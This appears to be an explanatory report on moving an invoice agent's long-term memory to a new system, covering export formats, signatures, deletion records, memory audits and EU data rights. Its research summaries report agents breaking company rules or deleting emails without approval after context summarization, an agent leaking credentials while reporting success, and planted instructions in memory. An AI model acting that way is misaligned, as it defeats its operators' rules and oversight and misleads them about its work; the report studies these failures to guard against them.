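| Time | In force from June | The agent applies 3% to an invoice from March |
| Status | Current; replaces the 2% rule | The agent finds both figures and picks one |
| Access rights | Finance staff and the invoice agent may read it | An agent that writes to suppliers tells Harlow how much it can add |
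| Deletions | The company has deleted a note about a Harlow employee's illness | An old backup brings the note back |

*Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) records a memory's lifecycle, availability, retention and validation separately instead of giving it a single status label. A rule can be current even though nobody has checked it, or outdated even though the company still has to keep it for the tax office.

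Google Cloud's Open Knowledge Format has fields for provenance, trust and lifecycle, but *MELD* (2026), a proposed protocol for merging the memories of several agents, points out that the format's lifecycle field covers a whole concept instead of each claim. If the manufacturer had one entry for Harlow, it couldn't mark the 2% as outdated and leave the payment terms in force.

If the old agent's note reads "allow 3%" and nothing more, the field for its source will be empty in every format.

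### Formats for whole agents and for conversations

Letta, a company whose software runs agents with long-term memory, has the broadest format. Letta's *AgentFile (.af)* describes a single file that holds the agent's instructions, message history, tools with their source code, model settings and memory blocks, which are short texts that stay in the model's context. An administrator can export an agent from one Letta server and load it into another. The export replaces passwords and similar secrets with empty values, so the administrator has to enter them again.

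The file leaves out archival memory, the larger store an agent searches when it needs something, although the documentation describes the file as containing everything needed to recreate exactly the same agent. Letta plans to add archival memory. If the invoice agent kept 40 rules in memory blocks and 2,180 supplier notes in archival memory, the file would contain the rules but not the notes. Other frameworks could "theoretically" load the file if their developers converted it. The format's code repository, Letta's *Agent File (.af)*, lists converters between frameworks as future work and features one example agent. For now, Agent File is mainly a way to back up agents and move them between Letta servers.

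*Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (Van Bussel, 2026) proposes a vendor-neutral description of an agent's goal, instructions, tools, preferred models and policies. The description also includes how the agent's memory is configured, which helps someone rebuild the agent but doesn't restore what it remembered.

The Data Transfer Initiative's conversation schema covers much less. *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) describes how the work began that year with Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi. The schema gives exported chats a standard structure for messages, context and metadata. A company needs this raw history if it wants a new model to write its own notes, so the schema could be more useful than its narrow scope suggests. It isn't designed for the old agent's notes, methods or open tasks. In *AI & Data Portability*, the Initiative also limits its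 aims to personal data, including personal data that customize a service. Harlow's surcharge terms are business data, so the manufacturer shouldn't count on this effort to cover them.

### Portable Memory in detail

Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), of the software company MacPaw, propose a format called Portable Memory in *Memory Belongs to the User*. An export is a folder of plain text files that anyone can open in a text editor, without an account. It has a file for each kind of record, with one record per line, plus a list of contents, a log of changes, a list of deletions and a checksum for every file. The 15 standard kinds of record include episodes, facts, procedures and "core profile blocks", which the agent should always see. A new system can therefore include these blocks in every prompt and leave the other records for search. New facts supersede old ones without overwriting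 them, so Harlow's 2% would remain on file next to the 3%.

Here is the Harlow exception as an episode, with invented values and no timestamp. It would be one line in the file.

```json
{"approvedBy":"controller",
 "confidence":0.9,
 "id":"ep_0412",
 "sourceEmail":"harlow-surcharge-june",
 "sourceType":"note",
 "summary":"From June, Harlow Castings may invoice up to 3%
 above the purchase order, for alloy surcharges only."}
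```

The manufacturer added the fields `approvedBy` and `sourceEmail` itself. A system that doesn't recognize a field or a type of record must keep it and include it unchanged in its exports. The controller's name would therefore survive two years in a product that doesn't track approvals, but that product would apply the 3% without checking who approved it.

The folder contains text but no embeddings. The receiving system computes its own, so old and new embeddings never end up in the same index.

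Much of the specification covers small formatting details. If one program writes a number as 1.0 and another writes it as 1, the checksums differ even though the value is the same. The format therefore fixes the order of fields and how to write numbers and dates. MacPaw publishes 26 test cases with the exact bytes a program should produce, and its Python and Swift programs pass all of them.

The treatment of deletions is the most distinctive part. Say that in May a Harlow employee explained a late correction by writing that he was in hospital. The agent saved the email as an episode and drew a fact from it. In September he asks the manufacturer to delete this, and the software removes both and writes a deletion record:

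```json
{"actor":"user",
 "deletedAt":"2026-09-14T09:30:00Z",
 "derived":{"chunkIDs":[],"edgeIDs":[],
   "embeddingCacheKeys":["emb_0377"],"entityIDs":[],
   "episodeLinkCount":0,"factIDs":["fact_0188"],
   "sentenceIDs":[]},
 "id":"tomb_0003",
 "op":"delete",
 "reason":"erasure request",
 "targetID":"ep_0377",
 "targetKind":"episode"}
```

The `derived` part lists what the software removed along with the episode, here one fact and one stored embedding. Suppose that in October the IT administrator notices some missing supplier notes and loads a backup from August, which still contains episode 377. An importer that added everything it found would restore the record of the hospital stay. Under Portable Memory, the importer applies deletion records before it adds anything, so it rejects the episode and imports the rest. MacPaw tested both programs with such an outdated folder.

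The protection works only if the system has the deletion record, and an August backup loaded into an empty system won't include a deletion made in September. The list of derived items includes only those the old software tracked, so a summary that mentioned the illness would survive if the software hadn't recorded the connection. The list, which MacPaw calls a "proof-of-reach", is closer to a signed statement, since a recipient can't use it to inspect the old vendor's disks.

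Products can support the format at four levels: exporting, importing, passing on deletions, and keeping a full audit trail with signed deletions. MacPaw plans to certify only products that reach the third level. Buyers should ask vendors which level they support, because a product at the first level may export perfectly but be unable to import. The format does not yet include access rights, so anyone who receives the folder can read everything in it. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues also leave open what should happen when two systems change the same record at once.

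### The Internet-Draft on memory bundles

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so a draft doesn't have the IETF's endorsement. The Internet-Draft *Memory Interchange Bundle Format for AI Agents* (Minh, 2026) proposes a single document in which each record has text, a creation date and one of eight types: fact, preference, decision, identity, pitfall, procedure, episode or goal.

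A record's type affects how long it lasts. Software must not silently delete or replace a preference, decision, identity claim, pitfall or procedure, but this rule doesn't protect facts. The new system has to keep the Harlow exception if the old vendor's software labeled it a decision, but may let it fade after a year without use if it was labeled a fact.

The records have no field for the original document or for the period in which something is true, though the manufacturer could write both into the text. A creation date of 14 June shows when the old agent wrote the note, but not that the 2% rule ended then. The lack of a place for deletion records is a bigger gap. Minh requires systems to erase a customer's data on request and leave it out of later exports, but without deletion records in the file, the August backup could restore the record of the hospital stay.

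Unlike Portable Memory, the bundle can include embeddings and the name of the model that made them. A receiver that doesn't support that model may discard them with a warning but must not quietly compute new ones during the import. Either rule prevents an index that mixes embeddings from different models. Minh also warns that someone can partly reconstruct a text from its embedding, so a company shouldn't send embeddings to a recipient it wouldn't trust with the text.

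### Hashes, signatures and access tokens

In *Portable Agent Memory*, Microsoft researcher Ravindran (2026) proposes a protocol that focuses on whether a recipient can trust a file. The protocol sorts memory into events, facts, methods, current work and identity (which includes preferences and policies). Each entry's ID is a hash, a short string that software calculates from the entry's contents and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.

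Entries also list the IDs of the entries they came from. The Harlow note would contain the ID of the June email. If someone changes 3% to 5% in the stored email, its recalculated hash no longer matches its ID. If they update the ID as well, the note refers to an entry that doesn't exist. An attacker could recalculate every ID in the file, so the exporter also signs a hash of the whole file with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but the attacker can't produce a valid signature without the private key. In Ravindran's tests, the software caught all 1,000 changes to entries and all 500 changes to the links between them.

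A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file. Several things a company might like to infer from it don't follow:

- The contents may be false. If a fraudster wrote the June email, the agent would have noted the 3% and the exporter would have signed it.
- The file may be incomplete. An export that misses every staff preference can have a perfectly good signature.
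- The file may be out of date, because August's signature is still valid in October.
- The key may belong to someone else, so the recipient needs a list of keys it trusts from another source.

Nor does it follow that the new agent will read the entry. *Memory Projection Records* (2026), another Internet-Draft, treats verifying a memory and recording what the software actually delivered to the model as separate questions. Ravindran's own loading software illustrates why. It scores each entry for the task at hand:

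relevance = 0.2 × recency + 0.3 × salience + 0.4 × similarity + 0.1 × depth.

Salience is the importance recorded with the entry, and depth favors original records over conclusions drawn from them. The software sends the model entries that score at least 0.7 word for word, condenses those between 0.3 and 0.7, and leaves out the rest. Suppose the Harlow note scores 0.2 for recency and 0.5 for each of the other factors. Its relevance is 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.44, so the software condenses it. The software condenses entries by choosing representative ones, so it may well leave out a rare exception.

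The software also tells the new model to treat everything it loads as information and never as instructions, which protects against commands an attacker has planted in memory. But the controller's wish for one message a day is an instruction, so the company should put it in the new agent's standing instructions instead of relying on the import.

Ravindran controls access with signed tokens. Each token specifies one agent, the entries it may use, what it may do with them and when the permission ends. The manufacturer could let a supplier-review agent read facts tagged "supplier" and derive new ones until 31 December, but not export them. In Ravindran's tests, the software rejected every token that was expired, revoked, forged or issued to a different agent. The restrictions apply only in software that checks the tokens, so they can't stop an outside vendor that already has the text from copying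 it.

Tracing sources also conflicts with limiting access. The software sends everything a shared entry came from so that the recipient can verify the entry. If the manufacturer shares only the Harlow note, it also shares the June email, including anything else Harlow's sales office wrote in it. Deletion is also weaker than in Portable Memory. Ravindran's method replaces the text with a placeholder, and authorized people can recover the original. This helps a company that hides something by mistake but does little for the man in hospital.

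In a pilot with 50 tasks and three older models, agents that received memory in this format kept an average of 84–88% of the previous agent's success rate, compared with 35% without memory. The pilot didn't include a plain text copy of the same memory, so it doesn't show how much the format contributed. No format would have fixed the poor notes in Goyal and Ray's experiment.

### Who may continue the agent's work

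If the manufacturer copies the agent's memory perfectly, two agents will remember the disputed credit note, and both may write to Harlow about it or approve the same payment. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, September 2026) addresses this problem in its proposal for agents that keep their identity, memory and code while the model, harness and server change. Under its principle that "copying memory does not copy authority", only one copy at a time may act as the continuation of the agent, and the people responsible for the agent decide which. The agent can help save its state and check the result, but it doesn't approve its own successor unless those people have deliberately given it that power.

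In a switch, the old agent first stops taking new work, and the software withdraws its authority before saving the memory and unfinished tasks. The new system checks the saved files, connects its own accounts and tools, loads the memory, and runs tests before it starts. Every activation gets a higher number than the last, and the software rejects actions that arrive with an old number. The agent doesn't automatically get any extra access the new server offers.

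The accounting system doesn't check these numbers, so they can't stop a copy that still has working passwords. The manufacturer should therefore revoke the old agent's access to the mailbox and the ledger before the new agent starts.

Zhao and Zhao moved one working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and its memory and the records of 22 past tasks survived. They also moved small tasks from Codex to another agent product, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. The tasks were simple sums and a person supervised every run, so the results show that the handover procedure works, but they don't show that an agent behaves the same afterward.

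### The case against a universal format

Zep's *The Private Agent Memory Fallacy* argues that a shared format for agent memory is a mistake. A standard must be simple for everyone to adopt it, but a simple standard reduces detailed preferences to generic tags. New vendors then have to collect the details again, which makes the standard redundant. The meaning of a record also depends on which app reads it. If a user's goal is to "feel healthy", a shopping app might recommend organic food while a calendar app books a doctor's appointment. Sharing memory also gives attackers more ways in. One poisoned entry could reach dozens of agents, and the companies involved could blame each other for the damage. Finally, vendors have little reason to give up data that keeps their customers from leaving.

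Zep sells memory software for agents, so it has an interest in customers not switching. It also knows the subject, and *MELD* rates its store as the closest of several public systems to what a merging protocol needs, with types and validity dates on every link. But Zep is criticizing a personal "wallet" of memories that a therapy chatbot, a shopping assistant and a car might share. The manufacturer wants to move records between two invoice agents that define a purchase order in much the same way.

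Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organization, gave the opposing view in *Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable* in June 2026. The Data Transfer Initiative (2026) cites it in support of doing more, while calling progress so far inconsistent and very incomplete. The maxim applies well to the invoice agent. The alternative to an imperfect transfer is usually starting again, and even a partial transfer makes a switch worthwhile sooner. Losing detail is also less serious when the reader is a language model. If the Harlow record arrives as a plain sentence without its structured dates, the new agent can still read "from June". And a format that preserves unknown fields doesn't have to reduce every record to the fields all vendors share.

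Zep's point about security is harder to answer, because hashes and signatures catch changes made in transit but not anything an attacker planted before the export. Still, copying and pasting a list of memories carries over the same planted content, and a standard file at least gives the company one place to look for it.

A common format may prove unnecessary. The Data Transfer Initiative suggests that an agent could connect to two services through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for giving AI systems access to outside tools, and copy data from one to the other. It warns that this may expose the data to another AI provider, and that someone could trick the agent into mishandling the data.

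### Status and adoption in December 2026

| Proposal | What it holds | What it leaves out | Status and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent File | Instructions, memory blocks, messages, tools, settings | Archival memory, secrets | In use between Letta servers; converters for other frameworks planned |
| Portable Memory | Text records, past versions, deletions | Access rights, embeddings | Proposal of July 2026; two programs from MacPaw and one MacPaw system that uses it |
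| Portable Agent Memory | Five kinds of entry, with links to sources and access tokens | Validity periods, irreversible deletion | Research protocol of May 2026 with a Python package |
| Minh's memory bundle | Eight types of record, links, optional embeddings | Original documents, validity periods, deletion records, access rights | One author's draft, due to expire on 16 December 2026 |
| Data Transfer Initiative's schema | Conversations | Notes, methods, open tasks | Listed as active |

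None of the large vendors appears to export memory in any of these formats. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues write that adoption of their own format is unproven and that the network effect they argue for doesn't exist yet. They have written converters for ChatGPT's chat exports, Claude's memory files and the memory system Mem0, so a customer can get data into the format without the vendor's help. The Data Transfer Initiative has more than a dozen connected services, but *Open infrastructure* makes clear that they belong to its older Data Transfer Project, which is separate from the conversation schema.

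The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, hosts a community group on agent memory interoperability. According to W3C's *AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group*, Russell Jackson proposed the group in May 2026 and it adopted its charter on 19 June. Community groups can publish reports but not W3C standards. This one plans to write usage profiles and tests for a protocol defined outside W3C, in an Internet-Draft called SAIHM. Jackson chairs the group and discloses that he also maintains SAIHM. The editor who handles independent submissions to the IETF has since stopped considering the draft and recommended taking the work to the IETF itself. People met there in July to discuss whether to form a working group on agent protocols. The W3C group still uses the draft as its reference.

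*Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026) had already proposed a format in February, with the same abbreviation as Ravindran's protocol. *The ApertoMemory Format* (Ferro, 2026) proposes one in which users encrypt their memories before a provider stores them. Nobody has compared the formats on the same memory. Jayaram and colleagues call for tests that move memory between different agents and stores and check whether behavior and governance are preserved. Such tests would be a better basis for choosing a format than a list of its fields.

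The manufacturer can keep its own copy of the memory without waiting for one format to become standard. It can store the copy as plain text records with the six kinds of information above, and convert them when it knows which product it is moving to. MacPaw's three converters average a few hundred lines of code each, so this is a modest job for one engineer. To test the conversion, the manufacturer can load the ten invented supplier notes from the exit rehearsal into the new product, export them again, and compare the two sets. Deleting one note before the export would also show whether it comes back.

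## Reading and checking memory before relying on it

Once the manufacturer has a plain-text copy of the invoice agent's memory, an auditor can read all 2,350 entries in about 78 hours, at two minutes each. She would then know what the store contains, but not which entries affect the agent's decisions. The agent may use the Harlow note to decide dozens of invoices a month, or it may never open the note because its standing instructions give the same figure. A remark that the controller likes to keep things cheap may look harmless but still change which suppliers the agent recommends.

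Reading more carefully doesn't solve this. As *DriftGuard* (2026) points out, neither an entry's relevance to the task nor how suspicious its wording is shows how the agent would have acted without it. In one of its examples, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories, follows one of them and leaks the user's credentials, yet reports a successful booking.

The session logs seem more promising, since they show which notes the agent retrieved for each invoice and whether its entry was correct. But Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that such logs can't show what any note contributes if the agent always retrieves the same number of notes. Suppose it always retrieves two, and its success rate is a baseline *b* plus a contribution from each note:

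success rate = *b* + *v*₁ + *v*₂.

Suppose every session in an agent's log has two notes, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time. Each note could be raising the success rate by 10 points from a baseline of 50%, or lowering it by 10 points from a baseline of 90%. More sessions with two notes can't distinguish these cases, although they may show that one note is better than another. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory tests, and none could be used to measure the value of a single memory. When the agent varied how many memories it retrieved and included some it had rarely used, the value became measurable for 79.7% of the memories in one large shared store. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points there but rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo.

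### Removing an entry and running the task again

The direct way to find out what a memory entry does is to run the same task with and without it. In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), an agent running on the model GLM-5.1 broke a company rule in 60% of runs when the summary of its earlier work omitted that rule. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the agent never broke it.

Changing an entry can be more informative than removing it. In a copy of the system, the auditor changes Harlow's tolerance from 3% to 4% and submits an invoice with an alloy surcharge of 3.5%. If the agent accepts the invoice, it is following the note. If it still objects, it is getting the figure from somewhere else. She has to repeat each run because models don't always act the same way. If an entry changes the result in one run out of five, she would miss the effect in ten reruns about 11% of the time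 (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

Removing entries one at a time can miss an error that appears twice. Suppose two notes both give Harlow's tolerance as 5%. If the auditor removes either, the other still misleads the agent, so both look harmless. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added false memories to long conversations and then tried to find them. One-at-a-time removal found 68.3% of the false memories when a single one caused the wrong answer. When two repeated the same error, it found 12.3% of them and corrected only 6.3% of the answers.

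Their remedy is to test combinations. The software adds the retrieved memories in random orders and averages how much each one changes the result. Whichever of the two false Harlow notes is added first causes the whole error, so over many orders each is assigned half the effect. This method found 83.2% of the repeated errors. Over all 745 cases, it found 85.9% of the false memories and corrected 82.3% of the answers. The agent in these tests retrieved only five memories per question. A company with a similar setup could try all 32 combinations, but 20 memories would allow more than a million.

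An entry may also seem to have no effect because the search never found it. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes that such an entry looks the same as a useless one. A company that deletes it can no longer find out which it was. Before deleting an entry, the auditor should therefore test the agent on a case that needs it. She should also let the agent retrieve as many entries as it does in live work, because the number can change its answer. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent answered a question correctly when it retrieved up to eight stored examples. With 12 or more, it repeated the doubling in those examples and answered 100 instead of 50.

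Testing all 2,350 entries on 400 invoices would take 940,000 runs. The auditor can start with entries that concern payments, have no other copy, or make no sense to anyone on staff.

### How memory changes behavior without a decision

An agent's behavior can shift even if nobody edits its instructions. In an October 2026 opinion piece in Mint, a technology consultant and venture capitalist argues that ordinary use can change the policy an agent effectively follows, and that quarterly reviews may miss the gradual change. The original papers support the three research findings the article relies on, but the findings have limits that a manager should know.

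*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents repeat what they did in similar past cases, which it calls "experience following". This helps if the stored work was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the error and save the result, leaving two bad examples to follow next time. The researchers gave each of three agents a small set of starting examples and compared ways of adding to it.

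| Agent's task | Add nothing | Add every case | Add only correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Detecting network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

The researchers picked out the correct cases by comparing them with known answers. When a language model picked them instead, the driving agent scored 37.0%, still worse than if it had added nothing. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and current models may copy less blindly. The results mean that the invoice agent shouldn't use its own uncorrected entries as examples, but they give no reason to discard the raw history.

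*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that stored preferences also affect unrelated tool settings. In one scenario, a user who skims novels asks an agent to merge a large product catalog, and the agent chooses "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive". The researchers tested eight models on 105 such scenarios. Depending on the model, 38–83% of the critical settings got worse when the memory contained such a preference, compared with 5–12% when it contained neutral facts. Widely used memory software often stored the preference as a general rule and dropped the personal context that would have shown it was irrelevant.

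Dabas and colleagues then had a model scan 6,062 publicly listed tools, and it flagged 608 as vulnerable, meaning they had settings that such preferences could affect. To check a sample, the researchers wrote scenarios designed to cause the problem, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If those rates hold for the rest, about 840 of the tools are vulnerable, so the scan probably missed some. But the scenarios are a worst case, because software had repeatedly revised them to make the effect as large as possible. Nobody knows how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its failure rate from 50% to 33%.

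Repeated summarizing can also strengthen a preference, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates. In the manufacturer's case, "use the cheapest carrier for samples" might become "prefers cheap carriers" and then "always choose the cheapest carrier".

The third finding is that an agent can lose its rules when its context is summarized. When the context fills up, the harness usually has a model summarize the work, and the agent continues from that summary. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one round of summarizing, the violation rate was 30% overall and 59% for two of the models. The 1,323 episodes that Mint mentions cover seven experimental conditions, so the 30% comes from 189 of them. Chen also asked for very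 short summaries, which lose more rules than long ones.

Violations rose most for company-specific rules, by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, which models often follow without being told. In a separate test, violations rose by 45 points when the rule was a memory entry but not at all when it was in the system message, the standing instructions that the harness doesn't summarize. Violations also depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model.

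Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary omitted 19% of the users' 269 requirements. It omitted 6% of those that described what to build, but about 36% of those that described how to work or what to leave alone. The invoice agent's summaries are therefore more likely to omit "ask before paying a new supplier" than "book freight separately".

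Salle and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents in those sessions then broke the missing rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured this for an agent that was supposed to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval. The agent never deleted anything before the summary, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30% of sessions. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced this to 13%.

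### Recording where each note came from

Removing an entry and rerunning the agent shows whether the entry influences the agent, but not whether the agent should rely on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing evidence in agents, makes this distinction. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The auditor therefore needs both the rerun and a check of the entry's source to decide what to do.

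| | Removing it changes decisions | No change found |
|---|---|---|
| A source supports it | Keep it, with a second copy elsewhere | Keep it in the archive |
| No source supports it | Find a source or stop using it; deal with these first | Label it unverified |

None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalog tests the whole chain from a source through memory to an action, so a buyer can't yet ask a vendor for its score on a standard provenance test. The survey also found that few systems protect their records against tampering, and few use detailed provenance for more than one purpose, such as both auditing and recovery from errors. The survey covers works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed some.

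*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that a memory store keep different types of claims apart, including observed events, reports from others, and unverified inferences. The manufacturer could add a type for decisions by its own staff.

| Type | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Harlow's invoice of 9 June was 2.6% above the order | An invoice with that amount arrived |
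| Told | Harlow's sales office wrote that surcharges can reach 3% | Harlow said so |
| Inferred | Harlow's surcharges follow the price of nickel | Nothing, until someone checks it |
| Decided | The controller approved up to 3% on 14 June | The agent may accept up to 3% |

A note that reads "Harlow: 3% allowed" merges all of these. It could mean that the controller approved the figure or only that Harlow asked for it.

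Under He and Yu's rules, an inference doesn't become an observation when the agent repeats it. Two notes drawn from the same email count as one source. Entries can expire, and if the company withdraws a source, every entry that depends on it alone loses its support. He and Yu tried the rules on 24 hand-written cases. Stating a claim without qualification would have been unsafe in 19 of them and safe in the other five. The rules handled all 24 correctly. A simpler check of source labels let 18 of the 19 unsafe claims through, because a label doesn't show that a permission has expired or that two notes have the same origin. He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases, and the test didn't involve a language model or search. The perfect score therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but live use would also depend on a model sorting the claims correctly.

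The harness should attach the link to the source automatically, because a model that writes its own citations can get them wrong. It should also log each change with the old and new values, the time and the person or session responsible. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a store that signs authorized changes, which makes unauthorized edits easier to spot. The store labels doubtful entries instead of deleting them, and later evidence can reverse a label while keeping it on record. In Saidi's own test, with 100 questions and 500 false passages, turning on the labels kept the false passages out of the search results and raised accuracy from 40% to 65%.

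### Accepting inherited memory

Before the new invoice agent uses the old store in live work, the manufacturer can take it through five steps.

1. **Quarantine the store.** The IT administrator loads it into a copy of the new agent that can't send email, change the ledger or write to any memory that other agents read. Imported memory can carry planted instructions, so all of it stays there until the checks are complete.
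2. **Check the sources.** The auditor sorts the entries by type. She traces every entry that affects payments or has no other copy, and a random sample of the rest. If a link leads nowhere, the entry stays in quarantine until someone confirms it. For the Harlow exception, she needs the controller's approval as well as Harlow's email.
3. **Remove stale and unauthorized instructions.** She searches for sentences that tell the agent what to do, with words like "always", "never" and "don't ask". For each one, she finds out who gave the instruction, whether that person had the authority, and whether it still applies. The rule about the cheapest carrier may come from one shipment of samples in February. She then deletes it or restores its limits. She also removes any note about keeping the agent itself in use.
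4. **Keep the mandate outside memory.** The article in Mint proposes a charter that the agent can't edit and that takes precedence over its memory, with any conflict serving as an early warning. One page may be enough to state what the agent may do, whom it must ask and what it must never do. Chen's results suggest putting this page in the system message. The 500-euro limit stays in the accounting software.
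5. **Retest on held-back cases.** These are cases that neither agent has seen, and their answers never enter the memory. Some should come in pairs that reveal a rule spreading too far, such as a 2.5% alloy surcharge from Harlow and the same surcharge from a supplier with no exception.

The company should repeat the last step every month, because the memory keeps changing after the handover. With 100 cases, a fall of two or three points is probably due to chance. But if the agent applies Harlow's exception to another supplier even once, someone should find out which note caused it. The article predicts that IT service firms will sell this kind of checking. A small manufacturer can do it with its own staff, as long as the people who tune the agent don't choose the cases.

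### The case for starting afresh

A perfect transfer also preserves the old agent's mistakes, and deleting the bad notes may not remove them. Suppose the old agent mistakenly wrote a rule to book Harlow's freight as material costs and followed it for a year. The auditor finds the rule and deletes it. The new model reads 60 past entries with freight booked this way, infers that this is the company's practice, and writes the same rule again.

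Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found associations between old rules and those that agents wrote later, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. They propose keeping only the records of past tasks and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent may write temporary guidance from similar records, which the software discards afterward. The table gives average success rates on new tasks in a simulated household, an online shop and a science laboratory.

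| What the agent keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Records | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Rules written from the records | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Records and rules | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% |

For Llama, adding stored rules to the records removed nearly all the benefit of memory. For Gemma, the strongest of the three, adding them helped slightly, and temporary guidance was barely better than keeping both records and rules. Stored rules may therefore do less harm with the best current models, which are much stronger than any of these. Every form of memory still did better than none, so the results support keeping the old agent's records and discarding its conclusions.

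Discarding everything usually loses more than it saves. In the earlier example, an agent that started with an empty store caused 300 extra failures over six months, which took up 150 hours of a clerk's time. The auditor needs about half that time to read every entry, though she would need more to trace the sources. Discarding the store also destroys anything that has no other copy, including Harlow's 3%.

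Starting afresh makes more sense for methods and preferences than for facts, because facts are easier to check against a source and a new model can often work out its own methods from corrected examples. The company can carry over the facts that pass the source check, correct the past entries it knows to be wrong, and have the new model write its own notes from the corrected history. It should start afresh with the whole store, facts included, if the old agent performs no better with its memory than without it, or if so few notes have sources that checking them would take longer than relearning the work. Either way, it can keep a sealed copy of the old store, which the new agent can't search, in case someone later asks why the company accepted 3%.

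## Who has a right to the memory

The invoice agent's store includes this invented note about a clerk at Harlow:

> Marek Bielik handles credit notes, and his direct line is 214. He replies within a day but accepts a disputed amount only after a second reminder. He probably needs his manager's approval for amounts above 1,000 euros.

Marek supplied the phone number himself, in his email signature. The agent worked out his habits from a year of emails and guessed at the approval limit.

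Three parties have a claim to this note. The manufacturer pays for the agent and relies on the note to chase credit notes. Marek is the person the note describes, as other notes describe Ines or the controller. The vendor's system wrote it, using methods the vendor may want to keep secret. EU law gives them separate rights to see the note, move it, hold parts back or have it deleted, but doesn't name any one of them as the owner.

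### What Marek can demand

The best-known right to move data is in Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It lets people receive the personal data they have provided to an organization, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another organization. Only the person the data describes has this right, so the manufacturer can't use it to get its agent's memory from the vendor. The right also applies only if the organization processes the data by automated means and on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with that person.

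Marek doesn't meet the last condition, because nobody asked for his consent and the manufacturer's contract is with Harlow. *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), by the EU privacy regulators of the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, mentions almost exactly this case. Work contact details that one business holds about another's staff fall outside Article 20 if the first business has neither their consent nor a contract with them.

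Even with Marek's consent, Article 20 might not cover most of the note. Under the guidelines, it covers data a person knowingly supplies and data an organization observes, such as a search history, but not data the organization creates by analyzing them, such as a credit score. The phone number would therefore be covered, but the guess about his manager would not. His habits are harder to classify because a model inferred them from his emails, which are observed data. On a strict reading, Article 20 would exclude much of what any agent writes in its notes. The regulators last revised the guidelines in 2017, before AI assistants kept such notes. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, has endorsed the guidelines.

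Marek's right of access under Article 15 is more useful to him. He can ask the manufacturer what data it holds about him, including inferred data, as the guidelines confirm. Other articles let him ask for corrections or deletion. He would send these requests to the manufacturer because it decides what the agent is for, and its contract with the vendor must require the vendor to help with them. The manufacturer normally has one month to respond, so it needs a way to find every entry that mentions him.

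For employees such as Ines, the guidelines recommend deciding case by case. An employee's consent often isn't valid, because the employee may not feel free to refuse. Ines's position is clearer with her personal ChatGPT account, because she has her own contract with OpenAI. She can demand her chats and the 120-word rule she dictated, but perhaps not a preference that ChatGPT inferred. If her chats mention Marek, the new provider may not use his details for its own purposes, such as marketing.

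### What the manufacturer can demand

The manufacturer's own rights come from the EU's Data Act (full text on EUR-Lex), which has applied since 12 September 2025. Its switching rules protect any customer of a "data processing service", including companies, and bind foreign vendors that serve customers in the EU. The Act's definition of that term describes cloud computing, and its introduction includes software provided as an online service, so a hosted invoice agent probably qualifies as a data processing service.

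The customer can take its "exportable data", which is the input and output data, including metadata, that its use of the service directly or indirectly generates or "cogenerates". Marek's emails are input data, and the agent's note about him is presumably output or cogenerated data. This right is broader than the one in Article 20 of the GDPR, because it also covers data the customer didn't provide, and the definition doesn't exclude inferences.

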